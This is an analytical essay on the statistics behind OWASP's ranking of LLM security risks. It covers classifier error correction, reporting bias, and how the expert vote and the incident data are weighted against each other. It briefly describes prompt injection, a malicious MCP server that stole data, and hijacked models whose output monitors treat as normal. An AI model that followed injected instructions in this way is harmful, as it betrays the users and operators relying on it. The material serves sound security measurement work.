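For one category, let λ be the true number of incidents, P the precision and R the recall. Rearranging the basic formula gives μ, the labelled count that the classifier should produce on average:

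μ = λ × R / P

The observed count varies around μ. The model describes this variation with a negative binomial distribution, in which the parameter φ controls the amount of extra scatter:

labelled count ~ NegativeBinomial(μ, φ), with variance μ + μ² / φ

The Poisson distribution has a variance of μ, so a count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and φ = 10 has a variance of 100 + 1,000 and a standard deviation of 33. The extra scatter is realistic for incident reports because they often arrive in clusters, for example when one researcher discloses dozens of similar flaws in a month. But a single count per category contains little information about φ, so the prior for φ can greatly affect the width of the rank intervals.

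Precision and recall have their own distributions. If c of n checked labels are correct and every precision was equally likely beforehand, the posterior is:

P ~ Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1)

Lambros and Wilson then drew 16,000 combinations of plausible values from the posterior. One draw might give category A a precision of 10% and a recall of 55%, which implies about 73 incidents if we ignore the scatter. Another might give it a precision of 25% and a recall of 40%, which implies 250. They ranked the categories in every draw, which gave each category a distribution of ranks, and reported its median and a 90% interval.

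This is better than correcting each count once and ranking the results, because a category with few checks gets a wide rank interval. But the interval is only as reliable as the priors and the gold set used to calculate it. Also, if each category is corrected separately, the corrected counts may not add up to the number of incidents in the collection.

### Does low precision raise or lower a count?

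Under the formula, low precision lowers the corrected count, and only poor recall raises it. With 400 labels and 50% recall, the corrected count is 720 if precision is 90%, but 104 if it is 13%. Lambros and Wilson write the opposite, that low precision leads to large upward corrections.

The sentence may use "precision" by mistake for "recall", or it may describe categories in which both are low. For instance, 400 labels with 13% precision and 5% recall would give an estimate of 1,040 incidents. A mistake in the code would be much more serious, because dividing by 13% instead of multiplying by it would make the estimate 59 times too high.

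Such a mistake is less likely given their finding that the correction removed the excess from categories in which the classifier had put too many incidents. A formula that raised counts for low precision would have increased the excess. Readers can also check this directly, because the repository includes the posterior estimates. For each category with measured error rates, the estimate should be close to labelled count × precision / recall.

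### What a recall of 1% implies

Nobody had measured recall for the AI-harm reports, so the model assumed about 1%. If the classifier found 20 genuine incidents of one kind in those reports, the corrected count would be:

20 / 0.01 = 2,000

Nearly all of that number comes from the assumed recall. The same 20 incidents imply a total of 200 if recall is 10% and 40 if it is 50%. Another category with 300 incidents would rank above this one in both cases, but far below it if recall is 1%.

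A recall of 1% is also impossible in this example if recall means the share of a category's incidents in the collection that the classifier finds. The collection would have to contain 2,000 incidents of one kind. AIAAIC supplied 342 labelled incidents, and even if all 1,075 incidents without a usable label also came from AIAAIC, the total would be only 1,417.

The figure could be a reasonable guess about incidents worldwide, most of which never reach a public database. Some victims may not notice an attack because, as RockCyber points out, an AI model that follows an attacker's instructions can give fluent, confident answers that monitoring systems treat as normal. But correcting labels cannot recover unreported incidents, and a gold set cannot measure how many there are. If the model adjusts AI-harm reports for missing incidents worldwide but adjusts vulnerability records only for classifier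 errors, the two corrected counts are not comparable.

Judging by the published figures, this assumption could affect the rank of Misinformation, which is second by incidents. Lambros and Wilson attribute that rank to cases from AIAAIC, of which there are at most 342. Weaponized LLM Abuse has 863 labels and an estimated precision of at least 50%, so it should have at least about 430 genuine incidents before any correction for recall, yet it ranks eighth. Either a very low assumed recall for AI-harm reports or a large number of vulnerability records filed under Misinformation would explain the difference.

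Rerunning the model from the public repository with recall set to 1%, 10% and 50% would show how much the recall assumption affects Misinformation's rank, and would not require paying for new classifications. If Misinformation stays near second place at all three values, the assumption has little effect. If it drops to the middle of the list, its rank by incidents is mostly a result of the prior.

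### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and researchers now use it for language models that label text. It replaces precision with the false-alarm rate, the share of incidents outside a category that the classifier wrongly puts in it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator from the two ways in which an incident can get a label:

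labelled share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (labelled share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the second source in the earlier example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 20 incidents in 1,000. This is correct, and the analyst doesn't need new precision checks to get it.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the method to security flaws in "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills as vulnerable. In a hand-checked sample of 200, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. The correction raised the estimate only slightly, to 26.5%, because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The uncertainty is much larger than this change, since sampling error in the detection and false-alarm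 rates alone adds about plus or minus 5 percentage points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They simulated a classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, using 1,000 machine-labelled items and 200 hand-labelled ones. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true share, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In tests on people's votes between chatbots, the raw labels distorted the ranking in some cases, and the correction brought it closer to the true order.

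For rare categories, Lee and colleagues' results suggest hand-labelling mostly incidents outside the category. If the classifier puts 10% of incidents in a category and makes both kinds of error equally often, the best split is about nine outside incidents for each one that truly belongs. Small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate matter more because that rate applies to many more incidents.

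The estimator fails when a category is so rare that false alarms far outnumber real cases. If 10 of 10,000 incidents are genuine and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the classifier wrongly adds about 100 others. A false-alarm rate of 1.1% would add another 10, as many as there are genuine cases. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids this problem by applying the correction only to records flagged by an earlier search, 78% of which were genuine.

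*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected estimate can be negative. If the classifier assigns 4% of incidents to a category and its estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, the estimated true share is −1.3%. Analysts usually replace negative values with zero, but several rare categories would then tie at the bottom of the ranking.

When a classifier has low recall, an empty category for a new threat is weak evidence that the threat is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI transaction agents and found only about a fifth of the kinds of defects that people found. In one test it reported no defects, which gives almost no information about the true rate. With a recall of 20%, a classifier would miss all ten genuine incidents in a category about 11% of the time.

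The correction also magnifies errors more when its denominator, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is smaller. An error of one percentage point in the labelled share becomes 1.3 points if the denominator is 0.75 and 10 points if it is 0.1. The method works only if the classifier is better than chance, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as recall being higher than the false-alarm rate.

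Finally, recall and false-alarm rates can also differ between sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark two other models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, the difference between the same judge's recall and false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates made the better model look worse, and the interval around the result excluded the true value. In a simulation where the difference was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the same correction made the comparison less accurate than using the raw labels.

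A classifier that recognises data leaks in technical advisories may miss them in news summaries, and resampling does not reveal this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 10,000 resamples to correct estimates of how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. The resamples allowed for chance variation in both the papers and the error rates. But the hand-labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the error rates also applied to those pairs, an assumption it describes as plausible but untested.

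### Correcting the total with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference uses hand labels to correct the machine's total directly. An analyst takes the machine's share for the whole collection, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a hand-labelled sample. If the machine puts 10% of the collection in a category, and in the sample people put 7% there and the machine 9%, the estimate is:

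10% + (7% − 9%) = 8%

The method needs a hand-labelled sample with the same mix of incidents as the collection. A random sample of the collection has the same mix on average, but a sample from another source does not. In the two-source example, the machine's share for the first source happens to be correct, at 20%, so the measured difference is zero. The method would therefore leave the machine's 6.5% for the second source unchanged, although the true share is 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased when the mix changed but the classifier's error rates did not.

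A later version, PPI++, copes better with weak classifiers. It starts from the hand-labelled share and uses the machine labels only as much as they reduce the error:

estimate = human share in sample + w × (machine share in collection − machine share in sample)

If the machine labels are uninformative, w should be close to zero, so the estimate is nearly the same as one from hand labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the classifier was poor.

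Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to samples in which some incidents are more likely to be chosen than others. The organisers set each incident's chance of selection in advance, and each correction by a reviewer then counts in inverse proportion to that chance.

For example, a machine puts 300 of 6,000 incidents in a category. Reviewers check half of those 300 and find that 130 are wrong, so each wrong label stands for two and the estimated excess is 260. They also check one in 20 of the other 5,700 and find 3 genuine cases that the machine missed, which stand for 60. The corrected count is:

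300 − 260 + 60 = 100

Most of the uncertainty comes from the three missed cases, which alone contribute a standard error of about 35 incidents. Checking more of the 5,700 would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than checking the rest of the 300.

An analyst can also use the corrected labels in later calculations, such as testing whether a category is growing. But the method requires every incident to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human review. It fails if reviewers pick the cases that look interesting, or if nobody recorded how they drew the sample. Like prediction-powered inference, it also treats the human labels as correct, so it would carry over any mistakes by the single reviewer of the OWASP gold set.

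### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene's model needs no gold set. It uses the pattern of agreement between several labellers, who can be people or language models, to estimate how accurate each of them is:

1. Take the majority label for each incident as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each labeller's confusion matrix from those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each incident, giving more weight to labellers who seem more reliable.
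4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each model is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The first two agree on 82% of incidents, and each agrees with the third on 74%. If their errors are independent and all three are better than chance, the first two must be right 90% of the time and the third 80%:

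0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If all three models made the same mistakes, they would agree on every incident, and the method would estimate that they made no errors. This is a serious problem because language models often share mistakes. The method can also produce the wrong answer when most labellers are worse than chance, and it has little data for rare categories.

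Other researchers could fit Dawid and Skene's model to the published votes of the three OWASP labelling models. They could then compare its accuracy estimates with the 54% match between the labelling models' consensus and the gold set. An estimate of 90% for the same incidents would suggest that the labelling models share many errors, that the gold set is wrong, or both.

### When hand labels alone are better

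A randomly drawn gold set can also be used to estimate each category's share directly, without machine labels. Lee and colleagues compared this direct estimate with using the same number of hand labels to correct a machine's labels with the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If the classifier is equally accurate for incidents inside and outside a category, their formula implies that the corrected estimate can be more precise than the direct one only when that accuracy is above about 85%. For a category with 5% of the incidents, the threshold is about 96%.

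None of the seven language models tested on the chatbot votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Labelling incidents with 20 overlapping categories is probably closer in difficulty to the chatbot votes.

Labelling 1,200 randomly chosen incidents by hand would give a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.2% for a category that makes up 5% of the collection. That interval is too wide to distinguish the category from one that makes up 6%, but it doesn't depend on any assumptions about precision or recall.

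## What should be done when the vote and the incident record disagree?

Correcting the incident counts does not make the incident ranking agree with the expert vote. Prompt Injection is 1st in the OWASP vote and 12th by incidents, while Misinformation is 13th in the vote and 2nd by incidents. Lambros and Wilson measured the agreement between the two rankings with a weighted kappa and got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

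Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so ranking a risk 3rd and 4th counts as a much smaller disagreement than ranking it 3rd and 15th. Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. On the conventional scale, 0.20 is "slight" agreement. The interval includes both zero, which two unrelated rankings would score on average, and values that indicate moderate agreement.

### Why 17 categories cannot settle the matter

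The calculation covers 17 of the 20 candidates, leaving out Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption. Nearly all the incidents in each of these three come from one kind of source, so the statistical model cannot check vulnerability records against AI-harm reports for them.

With so few categories, chance has a large effect. A common form of weighted kappa squares the distance between the two positions, and for complete rankings without ties it equals Spearman's correlation. Lambros and Wilson do not say which form they used, but with this one, the scores of unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of:

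1 / √(number of categories − 1) = 1 / √16 = 0.25

With 17 categories, about 90% of unrelated pairs of rankings would score between −0.41 and 0.41, and one in five would score at least 0.20. The rankings would need about 69 categories for a score of 0.20 to stand out from chance by the same standard. More incidents and respondents would make each category's position more precise, but they wouldn't increase the number of categories being compared.

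### The five largest gaps

The table gives each category's median rank among the 20 candidates, with its rank interval in brackets. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.

| Category | Vote | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
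| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Prompt Injection and Misinformation are the only categories whose vote and incident intervals do not overlap. Even for Prompt Injection, the incident data are compatible with 4th place. Only these two gaps could affect the published list, because the working group held back the other three categories.

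Two unrelated rankings of 20 categories would typically place six or seven of them at least nine places apart, so five gaps of this size are not surprising if the vote and the incidents have little to do with each other. Lambros and Wilson explain each gap without questioning the experts' judgment. They attribute fewer incidents than the vote suggests to good defences or new threats, and more incidents to broad categories. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could excuse a gap in either direction, so each should be tested separately.

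### Which incidents reach a database?

Reporting bias, where some kinds of incident are more likely than others to enter the record, affects all five gaps. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. A database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's scope.

Differences in the share of incidents that pass each stage multiply. Suppose 1,000 incidents of each of two kinds occur. If 80% of one kind pass each of the six stages, about 262 reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If 50% of the other kind pass each stage, about 16 do. The first kind would look about 17 times as common as the second, and correcting labelling errors could not reveal that they were equally frequent.

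According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be recorded are dramatic, new, obviously AI-related and suffered by English-speaking consumers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, also notes that databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used AIAAIC and two other collections to study 1,331 incidents involving children. It warns that such records favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and that a single product can generate many incidents.

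*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of records from one independent research site. Its counts therefore depend partly on who publishes, and companies with well-run disclosure programmes look worse than those that disclose little. *The Agent Incident Registry* states that its category counts do not support claims about which risks rank highest.

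### Prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count to strong defences and calls this a "defense effect", a reading that Invicti shares.

The explanation fits the incident record poorly, because most of the record consists of flaws, not successful attacks. A company that blocks an attack on its own chatbot does not remove the flaw from the record. Close attention from security teams could raise the count, because people who look for flaws find more of them. That seems to have happened with injection in ordinary web applications, where attackers insert commands into a database query or a web page. According to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), this older kind of injection is among the most tested categories and has the most CVE records.

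Security specialists also describe the defences as incomplete. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of OWASP calls prompt injection an unresolved problem in the architecture of generative AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Incomplete defences can still reduce successful attacks, but these accounts make it harder to assume that defences explain most of the gap.

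Lambros offers a stronger explanation, that prompt injection rarely fits the format of a CVE record. This would explain why heavy testing produces many records of web injection but few of prompt injection.

Labelling may also explain some of the gap, because a classifier can file a prompt injection under the damage it led to. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its separate list for AI agents. The experts may also overrate prompt injection, perhaps because it has headed the list for years.

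These explanations predict different evidence:

| Explanation for the low count | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many attempts, and far more successes where defences are weak |
| Databases do not record this kind of flaw | Many successful attacks in private company records but not in public ones |
| Classifiers file the attacks elsewhere | Reports in other categories that describe a prompt injection as the first step |
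| Experts overrate the risk | Little damage even where defences are weak |

Checking the labels would be the easiest test, since a reviewer could reread a few hundred incidents from other categories and note how each attack began. The other tests require data from companies. Suppose companies with strong filters log 5 successes in 10,000 attempted injections, while similar companies without filters log 800 in 10,000. That would be good evidence of a defence effect. If the companies without filters also had only 5 successes, it would count against the defence effect and suggest that the experts were too worried.

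*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such figures through partnerships with companies that run AI systems. It also calls for logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting problems, but AI has no equally established equivalent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed data on their own systems, while public databases contain only what someone published or volunteered. Mandatory reporting could close part of that gap.

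### Misinformation and weaponized abuse

Misinformation has the widest gap that affects the published list. Lambros and Wilson estimate a 99% probability that the vote and the incidents disagree about it, but they caution that this probability does not measure how underrated the risk is.

The official OWASP document treats the gap as a warning to practitioners. In a passage that Invicti quotes, it argues that fluent but wrong output triggers a decision or a tool call more often than voters assume. For example, a coding assistant might invent a security flaw and send an engineer looking for it.

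The incidents behind the ranking do not support that argument well, because Lambros and Wilson attribute the high count to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician usually gets the output they wanted. The video may do great harm, but it is not evidence of how often a company's AI assistant makes a costly mistake. A wrong answer that wastes three hours of an engineer's time is also much less likely to reach the news than a deepfake. Reporting bias could therefore inflate the Misinformation count while hiding many of the mistakes that worry OWASP.

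The best-supported explanation for this gap is that the category is broad, but that does not show that the experts are right. They may have been thinking of chatbots that misinform a reader rather than agents that act on false information. Two people could test whether the experts underrate Misinformation by sorting the 342 AIAAIC incidents into deliberate fakes and unintended errors and recalculating the ranking. If Misinformation stayed near the top when only unintended errors were counted, the experts would probably be underrating it.

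Weaponized LLM Abuse shows the same problem more clearly, because its broad definition also includes deepfakes and disinformation. The experts may have ranked it 17th because they saw most of these cases as harm done with AI, not as weaknesses in an LLM application. Incident data can't settle that difference, so OWASP has to decide whether its list covers harm that people do with language models or only flaws in products built on them. It then has to use the same definition in the survey and in the classifier's instructions.

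### Threats that may be too new

Lambros and Wilson attribute the low incident ranks of Persistent Memory Poisoning and MCP Tool Interface Exploitation to the novelty of these risks. The incident data contradict the experts less than the ranks suggest. Both categories have the same median and the same interval, 6th to 20th, which is wide enough to fit almost any view of how common they are.

Some evidence suggests that the incident record is moving closer to the vote on MCP. Help Net Security reports that researchers identified a package called postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in use. Its creator released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line of code that stole data. A separate MCP flaw, in software that hundreds of thousands of developers use, received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. According to the same article, the 2025 edition of an OWASP report on AI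 agents mostly listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition has vulnerability records, supplier advisories or breach reports for nearly every category.

The vote and the incident record could disagree for reasons other than novelty. A classifier could reasonably file postmark-mcp under Supply Chain, and the experts could have ranked both threats highly because they had recently read about them. A low incident count in the first year would be consistent with either a real emerging threat or a fashionable one.

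Later data can help distinguish these explanations. If MCP incidents remain rare after several years of widespread use, novelty will no longer be a good explanation for the low count. A rise in the count would be harder to interpret, because publicity increases reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this effect in the AI Incident Database, along with an opposite one, in which journalists stop covering failures that have become routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is the larger effect. Repeating the same security tests on a fixed set of products each year would avoid both reporting effects.

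### Does the low score reflect the categories or the experts?

In his RockCyber article, Lambros writes that the kappa of 0.20 is "telling you about our categories, not about our experts". He argues that people instinctively trust counts over opinions without asking whether the two measure the same thing. If they don't, a low score mostly reflects that difference.

The evidence supports Lambros on Misinformation and Weaponized LLM Abuse, where the definitions are too broad, and partly on Prompt Injection, where the databases are a poor fit. But kappa cannot identify the cause of a disagreement, because biased experts and badly drawn categories could produce the same score. Lambros acknowledges this elsewhere in the article, where he compares the vote and the record to two witnesses and writes that "we can't tell you which one is lying". That position is better supported than blaming the categories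 for every disagreement, which would prevent any incident data from counting against the experts.

Organisers could test his claim by redrawing the overlapping categories, having two people relabel the incidents and surveying the panel again with the new definitions. Agreement should rise if he is right. If it stayed near 0.20, expert bias and reporting bias would become more likely explanations.

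Lambros recommends spending money first on risks where the vote and the incidents agree. Sensitive Information Disclosure is near the top of both rankings. In a statement that OWASP published, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity instead names Excessive Agency as the clearest case of agreement.

Agreement between the vote and the incident record deserves some weight, but less than Lambros gives it when he calls the two sources independent. Security practitioners read about public incidents, so the same events can influence both rankings. Some agreement also occurs by chance. Two unrelated rankings of 20 risks would have an average of 1.25 risks in common in their top fives (5 × 5 / 20).

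### How the blend works

OWASP had to publish one order despite these disagreements. Lambros and Wilson describe a method that first puts the vote and the incidents on a common scale:

standardised score = (value − average) / standard deviation

A score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average risk. Positions in the vote run the other way, with 1 as the most serious, so their sign has to change. The blend then combines the scores:

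final score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

A computer does this for each of the 16,000 draws of incident rates, pairing each with a plausible expert ranking, and records every risk's position. The simulations allow for uncertainty in the vote and the corrected counts, but the weights stay the same.

Standardising can give one very common risk a lot of influence. Suppose one of ten risks has a rate of 1,000 incidents and the other nine have 100 each. The common risk gets an incident score of 3.0 and the others get −0.33. If the vote ranks them from 1 to 10, the vote scores range only from 1.57 to −1.57. Using the logarithms of the rates, or only their rank order, would reduce the effect of extreme values when the other rates vary.

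The three categories missing from the kappa calculation (Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption) get their positions from the vote alone. This sounds neutral, but giving the vote a weight of 1 has the same effect as assuming that the incident score would have matched it exactly:

0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × vote score = vote score

Assuming that a missing incident score equals the vote score helps risks with above-average votes. A risk with a vote score of 1.0 and no usable incident data keeps its 1.0, while one with a vote score of 1.2 and an incident score of 0, which is average, gets 0.9. The second risk then ranks lower even though the experts considered it more serious. Since the vote and the incidents agree only weakly, it would be more reasonable to assume that a missing incident score is close to average.

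### What the weights decide

In this invented example, the experts prefer risk A and the incidents favour risk B:

| | Vote score | Incident score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Risk B | −0.5 | 1.7 |

With OWASP's weights, A scores 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × (−0.3) = 1.28, and B scores 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.7 = 0.05. Other weights give other results:

| Weight on the vote | Risk A | Risk B | Higher risk |
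|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.05 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.82 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.15 | B |

A leads by 2.3 in the vote and B leads by 2.0 in the incidents. The order reverses when the vote's weight falls below:

2.0 / (2.0 + 2.3) ≈ 0.47

If the vote has a weight of 0.75, a risk that trails in the vote must lead in the incident record by three times as much to make up the difference. B would need to lead by 6.9 standard deviations, which is impossible in a list of 20.

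A large fixed weight on the vote therefore makes the final list stable by design. Even with random numbers in place of the incident scores, the final scores would still correlate with the vote at about 0.95. Lambros and Wilson correctly write that weak agreement and a stable ranking are "not in tension", but the stability comes mainly from the weights. It is not evidence that the vote is accurate or that the incident data are sound.

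Help Net Security reports that OWASP's project leads defend the weights by arguing that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgment. That is a fair reason to give the vote more than half the weight, but not a reason to choose 0.75 over 0.6 or 0.9. Publishing the ranking under several weights would show readers which positions depend on the choice of weight.

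The leads also say that a quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk to another tier when belief and evidence diverge sharply. Misinformation had the widest such gap on the published list and still finished in the bottom tier. Help Net Security attributes Misinformation's two-place rise to the incidents, but that rise is relative to the 2025 list. Measuring the incidents' effect would require comparing the final order with the order from the 2026 vote alone.

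### Three tiers instead of ten places

Lambros and Wilson report their results in three tiers, because many of the simulated positions overlap:

| Tier | Categories | Simulated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure | In the top three in 99% and 95% of simulations |
| Middle | Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning | Overlapping positions |
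| Bottom | Unbounded Consumption | In the top five in about a third of simulations |
| Bottom | Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Improper Output Handling | Each in the top five in under 5% of simulations |

The 99% means that Prompt Injection almost always reaches the top three under these weights, not that it has a 99% chance of really being one of the three most serious risks.

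Even first place depends on the method. Sensitive Information Disclosure came first when Lambros and Wilson combined only the positions and ignored the size of the differences. The two methods otherwise gave similar orders. Among the ten risks, about 3 of the 45 pairs changed order, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.87.

The official list still gives every risk its own number. This changes what readers can conclude, although Lambros and Wilson call it a difference of presentation. News reports called Misinformation's move from ninth to seventh significant, although the simulations do not separate the last four places. The evidence supports Improper Output Handling's fall from fifth place to the bottom tier much better than it supports its exact position of tenth.

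Tiers hide disagreement between the vote and the incident record. Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure share the top tier, but the incidents clearly support that placement only for Sensitive Information Disclosure. The tier boundaries are also partly a matter of judgment, since Unbounded Consumption reaches the top five far more often than the other risks in its tier.

### Publishing both rankings

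OWASP could print the vote rank and the incident rank side by side, with their uncertainty intervals. Readers would see that Prompt Injection ranks 1st in the vote and 12th in the incident record, and could look up why. No one would have to decide how much weight to give each ranking, and next year's readers could check whether the gaps between them had closed.

The drawback of two rankings is that they make it easy for a team with a limited budget to pick the more convenient one when deciding what to do first. OWASP could avoid this by keeping the tiers as its main recommendation and showing both ranks beside each risk. This is better than a single numbered list when the two sources agree so weakly, because it gives teams a default order without hiding the disputed cases.

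### Weighting by measured reliability

Instead of choosing the weights in advance, an analyst can derive them from the size of each source's errors. If the errors are independent, the most precise average uses:

weight on vote = incident error² / (incident error² + vote error²)

A vote weight of 0.75 is correct if the incident score's typical error is about 1.7 times the vote score's. If the two errors are equal, each source should get half the weight.

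The vote's weight can also differ between risks. As a rough illustration, the width of a rank interval can stand in for the error. Misinformation's interval is 7 places wide in the vote (9 to 16) and 4 places wide in the incidents (1 to 5), so the vote's weight would be 4² / (4² + 7²), or about 0.25. Misinformation's average rank would then be 4.7, compared with 10.3 under OWASP's vote weight of 0.75. Prompt Injection would stay first, because its vote interval is so narrow that the vote would get more than 99% of the weight.

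A narrow interval shows only that a result is repeatable. It does not show that deepfakes belong in the Misinformation category, or that experts who agree about prompt injection are right. Weighting the vote and the incident record by interval width would therefore give extra weight to a source that was consistently wrong. This weighting becomes useful once organisers can measure accuracy, for example by checking both sources against private records from a sample of companies.

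Until then, a simple check can show how much reporting bias it would take to reverse a ranking. If one category has three times as many recorded incidents as another, their order is wrong only if the first category's incidents are more than three times as likely to be reported. In the funnel example, moderate gaps at each stage produced a 17-fold difference, so a threefold lead is not reliable. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes formal bounds that follow the same logic and widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

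### How the web-application Top 10 combines data and opinion

OWASP relies mainly on data for its older and better-known list, the Top 10 for web applications. For the 2025 edition, it chose eight of the ten categories from data and two from a community survey.

The data came from security companies and other organisations that had tested more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested and how many had the weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four, so automated tools that list every instance don't inflate the numbers. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one of the weaknesses in Broken Access Control, the top category.

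Cryptographic Failures had a slightly higher prevalence, 3.80%, but came fourth. OWASP also considered how easy each weakness is to exploit and how much damage it can do, which it estimated from severity scores in CVE records.

The survey covers risks that tests tend to miss. OWASP explains that researchers need time to find a new kind of weakness and develop a test for it, and that companies may take years to run the test at scale. Survey respondents voted Security Logging and Alerting Failures onto the list in ninth place, because the category will always be underrepresented in test data. They also overwhelmingly chose Software Supply Chain Failures as a top concern. That category came third despite having the fewest occurrences in the data, but it also had the highest average severity scores.

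In *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader argues that the rise of supply chain failures in the ranking validates combining data with surveys. The argument is partly circular, because survey respondents helped determine that ranking. A later increase in supply chain failures in the test data would be better evidence.

If OWASP applied the same rule to the 20 LLM candidates, Misinformation would be near the top, and Prompt Injection would need one of the two survey places to make the list. Persistent Memory Poisoning would be a strong contender for the other. That list would be very different from the published one but no more reliable, because the LLM incident record is much weaker than the web data. Nobody knows how many LLM applications the 6,639 incidents came from, so the counts cannot show what share of applications has each problem.

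OWASP could start collecting that information by asking companies that test LLM applications how many applications they tested and how many had each weakness, as it does for the web list. Such data would help most with prompt injection. Testers can try an attack on every application, whether or not anyone has reported one, and can record separately whether the model followed the malicious instruction and whether the surrounding system prevented damage.
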